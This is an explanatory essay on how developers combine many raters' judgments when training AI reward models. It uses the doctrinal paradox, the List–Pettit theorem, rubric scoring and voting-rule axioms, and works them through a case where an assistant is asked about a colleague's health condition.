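Voting helps only if most judges are more often right than wrong and don't share errors. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 35%. Voudouris and colleagues have argued on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could better resist exploitation, and Carro and colleagues found some support for this in AI judges that discussed their verdicts. When all three judges were copies of one model, those in a correct minority gave in more often (26%) than those in a mistaken minority (18%). When the judges were different models with different personas, the figures were 19% and 26%, respectively. These results cast doubt on the assumption that lies are harder to defend than to refute, at least when similar judges discuss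 a question.

On questions of value, it can be hard to tell what counts as exploitation. A debater that describes the colleague's fear of losing a job may be exploiting the rater's sympathy. But sympathy for people whose secrets get out may also be the reason the rater accepted J2. The opposing debater can point out the emotional appeal, and the developers can repeat the debate without it. If the verdict changes, they still have to ask the rater which verdict to keep.

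## Combining the judgments of several raters

Reward models usually learn from many raters, so developers still have to combine the raters' judgments after each rater has resolved their own conflicts. Suppose three raters, Ana, Ben and Cleo, all accept J1, J2 and J3. The developers show each of them the colleague case separately, and each resolves the conflict by giving up one rule for cases of this kind.

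| | J1: no falsehoods | J2: keep confidences | J3: answer questions | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Accepts | Accepts | Gives up | DECLINE |
| Ben | Accepts | Gives up | Accepts | TELL |
| Cleo | Gives up | Accepts | Accepts | DENY |
| Majority | Accepts, 2–1 | Accepts, 2–1 | Accepts, 2–1 | None |

Each rater's judgments are now consistent, but the group's can still conflict. If the group accepts every rule that most of its members accept, it accepts all three, and no reply can follow them all.

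The group ends up in this position whenever each rule is given up by fewer than half the raters. If raters decide independently and are equally likely to give up each rule, this happens 22% of the time with three raters, 63% with eleven and more than 99% with 101. Hiring more raters therefore helps only if most people would give up the same rule.

### A paradox from the courts

Judgment aggregation is the study of how groups can combine their members' judgments on connected questions. In its standard example, which List and Pettit (2002) describe in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, three judges have to decide a breach-of-contract claim. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

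| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In a conclusion-first procedure, the judges vote directly on liability, and the defendant wins. If they instead use a premise-first procedure, voting on the contract and the breach and deriving the verdict from the results, the defendant loses. Legal scholars call this discrepancy the doctrinal paradox.

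The two procedures can differ even when everyone agrees on the conclusion. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Each would do so only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each rejects a different claim, so all three oppose the purchase, yet two of the three accept each claim. Ana, Ben and Cleo's judgments have the same pattern.

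*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) explains when majority voting among consistent people can produce a contradiction. This requires a minimal inconsistent set of at least three judgments, meaning judgments that conflict as a whole but not once any one is removed. Two judgments that contradict each other can't both win, because any two majorities share at least one member, who would have to accept both. Three majorities may have no member in common, so three judgments that conflict only as a whole can all win. If raters' rules clashed only in pairs, developers could make each rater's rules consistent and then take a majority vote on every rule without producing a contradiction.

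### The List–Pettit theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem is not specific to majority voting. They consider any procedure that turns the members' judgments into a group judgment, and require three things of it:

- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for every combination of judgments, provided that each person's own judgments are rational.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which judgments.
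- **Systematicity:** the group's verdict on a question depends only on the members' verdicts on that question, and in the same way for every question.

The group's judgments must also be complete (the group takes a side on every question), consistent, and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). No procedure can meet all these requirements if the questions include two separate statements and the claim that both are true.

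Ana, Ben and Cleo's table shows why. Suppose the group has to decide, for each rule, whether the reply should keep it. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters. Each rule has two supporters, so the group must accept all three rules or reject all three. Neither is possible, because TELL, DENY and DECLINE each keep two rules. Using a threshold other than a simple majority does not help.

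Giving up anonymity alone helps little. List reports a result by Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe for any set of questions containing a minimal inconsistent set of three or more. If extra support can never turn an acceptance into a rejection, the only procedures that meet the remaining requirements always copy the same person's judgments.

### Applying the escapes to the table

Groups reach decisions, so they must give up at least one of the requirements. With a premise-first procedure, they give up systematicity, because they vote on some questions and derive the answers to others. If the developers choose J1 and J2 as premises, both pass, so the group must reject J3 and the assistant declines. The assistant tells if the premises are J1 and J3, and lies if they are J2 and J3.

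In a conclusion-first procedure, the raters vote on the reply and the group takes no position on the rules, so the procedure does not satisfy completeness. Ana, Ben and Cleo each vote for a different reply, which results in a tie.

The group can also choose the consistent set of judgments with the smallest total distance from its members' judgments. One way to measure distance is to count the rules on which two positions differ. Any two of the three raters differ on two rules, so each rater's position has a total distance of 0 + 2 + 2 = 4, and the result is again a tie. This method also violates systematicity, because the group's verdict on one rule can depend on what members think about the others, but it doesn't favour any rule in advance.

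Adding raters can break the ties. Suppose three raters agree with Ana, two with Ben and two with Cleo. J1 and J2 each have five supporters out of seven and J3 has four, so the majorities still conflict.

| Procedure | Three raters | Seven raters |
|---|---|---|
| Premises J1 and J2 | DECLINE | DECLINE |
| Premises J1 and J3 | TELL | TELL |
| Premises J2 and J3 | DENY | DENY |
| Conclusion first | Three-way tie | DECLINE, with 3 of 7 votes |
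| Nearest consistent set | Three-way tie | DECLINE, at distance 8 against 10 and 10 |

In this example, the nearest set is always the position that the most raters hold, because all the positions are equally far apart. The premise-first results depend entirely on who picks the premises. List and Pettit point out that no judgments are naturally premises, and that one person may treat as a premise what another treats as a conclusion.

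Raters can also manipulate these procedures. If J1 and J2 are the premises, honest voting leads to DECLINE, so the assistant doesn't answer. Cleo, who accepts J3, could pretend to reject J2, as Ben does. J2 would then lose by two votes to one, and the assistant would answer truthfully. According to List, a procedure is immune to this kind of manipulation only if it decides each question separately and extra support never counts against a judgment.

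Another option is to require more than a simple majority. If the largest minimal inconsistent set has k members, a threshold above (k − 1)/k guarantees that the accepted rules are consistent. Here k is 3, so a rule needs more than two thirds of the votes. Each of the three rules gets exactly two thirds, so the group accepts none of them and the assistant has no guidance.

Majority voting would work without any of these changes if the raters were less divided. If nobody gave up honesty, every rater would choose TELL or DECLINE, J1 would pass unanimously, and a majority would decide between J2 and J3 (barring ties). This solution gives up universal domain because it works only for some combinations of judgments, and developers can't assume that their raters will produce one of those combinations.

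### Rubrics and overall verdicts

Developers already use both procedures in training, usually with an AI model as the judge. A rubric is a checklist of criteria for a good reply. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the standard method, called explicit aggregation, in which the judge marks each criterion as met or not met and a formula combines the marks:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total positive weight

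Criteria for bad behaviour have negative weights, and scores outside 0 to 1 are set to the nearest limit. This method is premise-first. Implicit aggregation is conclusion-first, because the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one score.

If the rubric consists of J1, J2 and J3 with equal weights, TELL, DENY and DECLINE each score 2/3. Unequal weights break the tie, as in the weighted repair described earlier.

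With several raters, a reply can also pass a rubric even though every rater rejects it. Suppose the assistant answers the question about the colleague by remarking that many people manage a health condition at work. Ana, Ben and Cleo have agreed to accept a reply only if it meets all three criteria, but they interpret this remark differently.

| | Honest? | Discreet? | Answers the question? | Acceptable? |
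|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the developers take a majority vote on each criterion, the remark scores 1 and beats the other three replies. If they ask for overall verdicts, every rater fails it. If they average the marks on each criterion, it scores 2/3 and ties with the other replies.

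*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) notes that averaging has its own version of the paradox. Suppose raters estimate the expected harm of a disclosure by multiplying the chance that the secret spreads by the damage if it does. One rater estimates a 10% chance and damage of 10, another a 50% chance and damage of 2. Both put the expected harm at 1, but multiplying the average chance (30%) by the average damage (6) gives 1.8.

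Much of the recent work on rubrics keeps the premise-first procedure and changes the formula. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* focuses on compensation, in which a reply that misses a critical criterion makes up the lost score on easier ones. Its comparisons keep the criteria and the training algorithm the same to isolate the effect of aggregation. One alternative it tests gives credit for a group of criteria only if the reply meets all of them.

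*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a gate to prevent compensation. A reply scores zero if it fails any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more of them. If J1, J2 and J3 are all essential, every reply about the colleague scores zero and the assistant learns nothing from the case. If only honesty is essential, DENY scores zero while TELL and DECLINE still score 2/3. Deciding which criteria are essential is therefore much like choosing the premises.

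Criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) finds that the gap between a judge's scores for replies that meet a criterion and replies that do not can vary between criteria. Suppose an AI judge gives 0.9 to honest replies and 0.1 to false ones, 0.75 to answers and 0.25 to refusals, but only 0.6 to discreet replies and 0.4 to indiscreet ones. TELL then has a total of 2.05, DECLINE 1.75 and DENY 1.45. The assistant would learn to disclose the epilepsy because the judge's scores for discretion are closer together, even though all three criteria have the same weight.

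A simple sum also ignores connections between criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of these connections to adjust each criterion's score. In the colleague case, developers might count a reply as answering the question only if the answer is true. DENY would then lose its credit for answering and drop to 1/3, but TELL and DECLINE would still be tied.

Two other projects compare the procedures directly. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) measures whether an AI judge's verdict on a whole set of rules is consistent with its verdicts on the individual rules. If the judge finds that a reply violates any rule, it should find that the reply violates the set. If it finds no violation but is unsure about at least one rule, it should be unsure about the set. By this standard, a judge is inconsistent if it says that DECLINE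 breaks J3 but is acceptable overall, though it may be making a sensible exception to J3.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) starts from a written list of principles and compares several ways of using it to choose between two replies. An AI judge can read the whole list and pick a reply, or each principle can cast a vote. The votes can be decided by majority, or by a priority method that follows the relevant principle that best predicts the original human choices. The project measures how often each method reproduces those choices and how often the methods agree. When they disagree, the list alone does not determine the choice, and the result depends on the method. For TELL and DENY, honesty favours TELL, secrecy favours DENY and J3 favours neither. A majority vote is therefore tied, while the priority method follows whichever of honesty and secrecy better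 predicts the human choices.

Overall verdicts are harder to explain, but they can reflect priorities that a sum cannot. Kitch and Shah cite a 2025 study of kidney allocation in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. They also prove that, for some ways of combining criteria, the best weighted sum has error of the same order as random guessing. Developers who use a rubric therefore need both a list of criteria and evidence about how their raters combine them.

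### Axioms for reward models

Even without a rubric, training a reward model on many raters' comparisons combines their judgments. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should choose deliberately how to combine them, with help from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. They propose that several people rank the same replies and that developers combine the rankings with an explicit voting rule before training the reward model. In one of their examples, 23 people rank three options, and three well-known voting rules pick three different winners.

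Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested reward learning against two axioms:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every rater prefers A to B, A gets the higher score.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some possible scores would rank every pair as the majority does, the learned scores do so.

Bradley–Terry training can violate Pareto optimality when scores are weighted sums of a reply's features. Ge and colleagues prove that it can also violate the second axiom, and that a broad family of similar methods violates both axioms. They designed a voting rule over rankings that satisfies both, but it is harder to fit into ordinary training.

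Training can reverse a preference that all raters share. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how with an example that needs only one rater. Suppose the rater cares about two features and gives the second twice as much weight as the first. Reply A has 1 of the first feature and 0 of the second, B has 0 of both, and C has −0.01 of the first and 0.01 of the second. The rater's order is A, C, B. If training limits the overall size of the weights, it puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, because that feature accounts for the large differences between A and the other two replies. B then scores slightly higher than C. When several raters disagree, their conflicting comparisons limit the weights in a similar way.

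Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward model is more flexible, either a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with bounded weights. In an idealised setting, they restore it for weighted sums by choosing comparisons in which the differences between the two options are all the same length and spread evenly over all directions, though pairwise majority consistency can still fail.

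These axioms rule out bad methods, but they don't settle the colleague case. Suppose Ana ranks the replies DECLINE, TELL, DENY; Ben ranks them TELL, DENY, DECLINE; and Cleo ranks them DENY, DECLINE, TELL. The raters aren't unanimous on any pair, and the majorities form a cycle, so neither Pareto optimality nor pairwise majority consistency requires anything here.

According to a later paper, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, developers who collect only one comparison per rater can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two replies from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per rater can be enough under certain conditions. To find contradictions, developers also need several judgments from the same person. If a pooled dataset omitted rater identities, they couldn't tell whether a cycle came from one inconsistent rater or from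 Ana, Ben and Cleo.

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) learns a separate small reward model for each rater. A jury of these models ranks several candidate replies, and a voting rule picks the winner, which makes the procedure conclusion-first. In a test with simulated raters from different centuries, changing the jury's members or the voting rule could substantially change the outcome. But people can inspect and debate these choices, unlike the formula hidden in ordinary training.

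### One rater as a committee

The voters in social choice theory do not have to be people. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that ethical principles could vote on an AI system's replies, and Hollender and Kraiczy apply this interpretation to models trained on written principles. Developers could similarly treat the invented rater as a committee of selves, each with its own consistent ranking. If the selves have Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's rankings, their majority preferences form the same cycle as the rater's.

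In this model, a person can have inconsistent preferences even though each self is consistent. The model's predictions depend on how the committee works. If a randomly chosen self answers each question, the committee behaves like a pool of consistent people, and, as noted earlier, no such pool could produce the rater's choice rates in the long run. If the selves vote before every answer and the majority always wins, the rater makes the same choice every time a pair comes up. The rater's choices therefore fit a voting committee with occasional slips better than a committee in which a random self answers. But they fit equally well if there are no selves and each pair of replies brings a different value to mind.

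Even if the model describes the rater's choices well, it gives developers little guidance on which reply to train. The List–Pettit theorem applies to a committee of selves as it does to a committee of people, so developers must still choose whether to combine judgments by premises, conclusions or distances. The case for anonymity is also weaker. Ana, Ben and Cleo can each claim an equal say because they are people, but that reason doesn't apply to honesty and secrecy, and the rater may have good reason to give one of them more weight.

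A single rater can resolve a conflict by revising any of their own judgments, whereas members of a group can't revise each other's. If developers settle a single rater's conflict with a voting formula, they take that choice away from the rater. The committee model is therefore more useful for predicting what a rater will choose than for deciding for them.

### Reconciling before or after combining

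If the developers combine the judgments before anyone notices the contradiction, it stays hidden in the group's list, because Ana, Ben and Cleo each accept all three rules. If the developers point it out later, the raters can discuss it and may agree on which rule to give up. List and Pettit mention that discussion might lead to agreement, but they also cite doubts about whether it does. The first speaker may influence the others, and the developers would not know what each rater would have decided alone.

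If each rater reconciles first, the developers learn that the group is split three ways, which they could not see from the unanimous votes. They can then show the raters the table and ask for a joint decision. This order takes longer, but it preserves the independent judgments and still allows discussion.

It also lets raters explain the limits of what they gave up. Ben may want to disclose the epilepsy only if someone could be in danger, and Ana may want to refuse only if nobody is. They can then both accept a rule that protects medical secrets except in an emergency. Two of the three raters would support this position, while none of the original three positions had a majority.

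### Who decides for the group

If the raters still disagree, someone has to choose the premises, set the weights or break the tie. List and Pettit describe letting one person or a small body decide only when the group's judgments conflict, with members able to appeal. A developer could set up such a body, but the raters' votes don't show who should sit on it. A company that wants a more forthcoming assistant could choose J1 and J3 as premises, cite the majorities for both, and present TELL as the raters' decision. Conitzer and colleagues similarly worry that developers could remove inconvenient feedback by correcting individual raters.

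Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone the AI system will affect and discuss ways to choose a smaller group to speak for them, such as representative sampling, elections and delegation. Developers have often recruited raters through online labour platforms instead. That may be good enough when the question has a right answer and raters only supply evidence about it, and developers can then reasonably give more weight to the raters who are most often correct. But which rule to give up is a question of value, and being a reliable rater does not give someone the right to decide it for other people.

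In the colleague case, the colleague has the most to lose but is neither a rater nor the user. A panel of only curious users might vote unanimously for TELL, and the vote would be consistent under every procedure in this section. Conitzer and colleagues also consider building separate AI systems for groups that disagree, so Ben's group could have an assistant that tells and Ana's group one that declines. But whether the colleague's secret was kept would then depend on which assistant the user asked.
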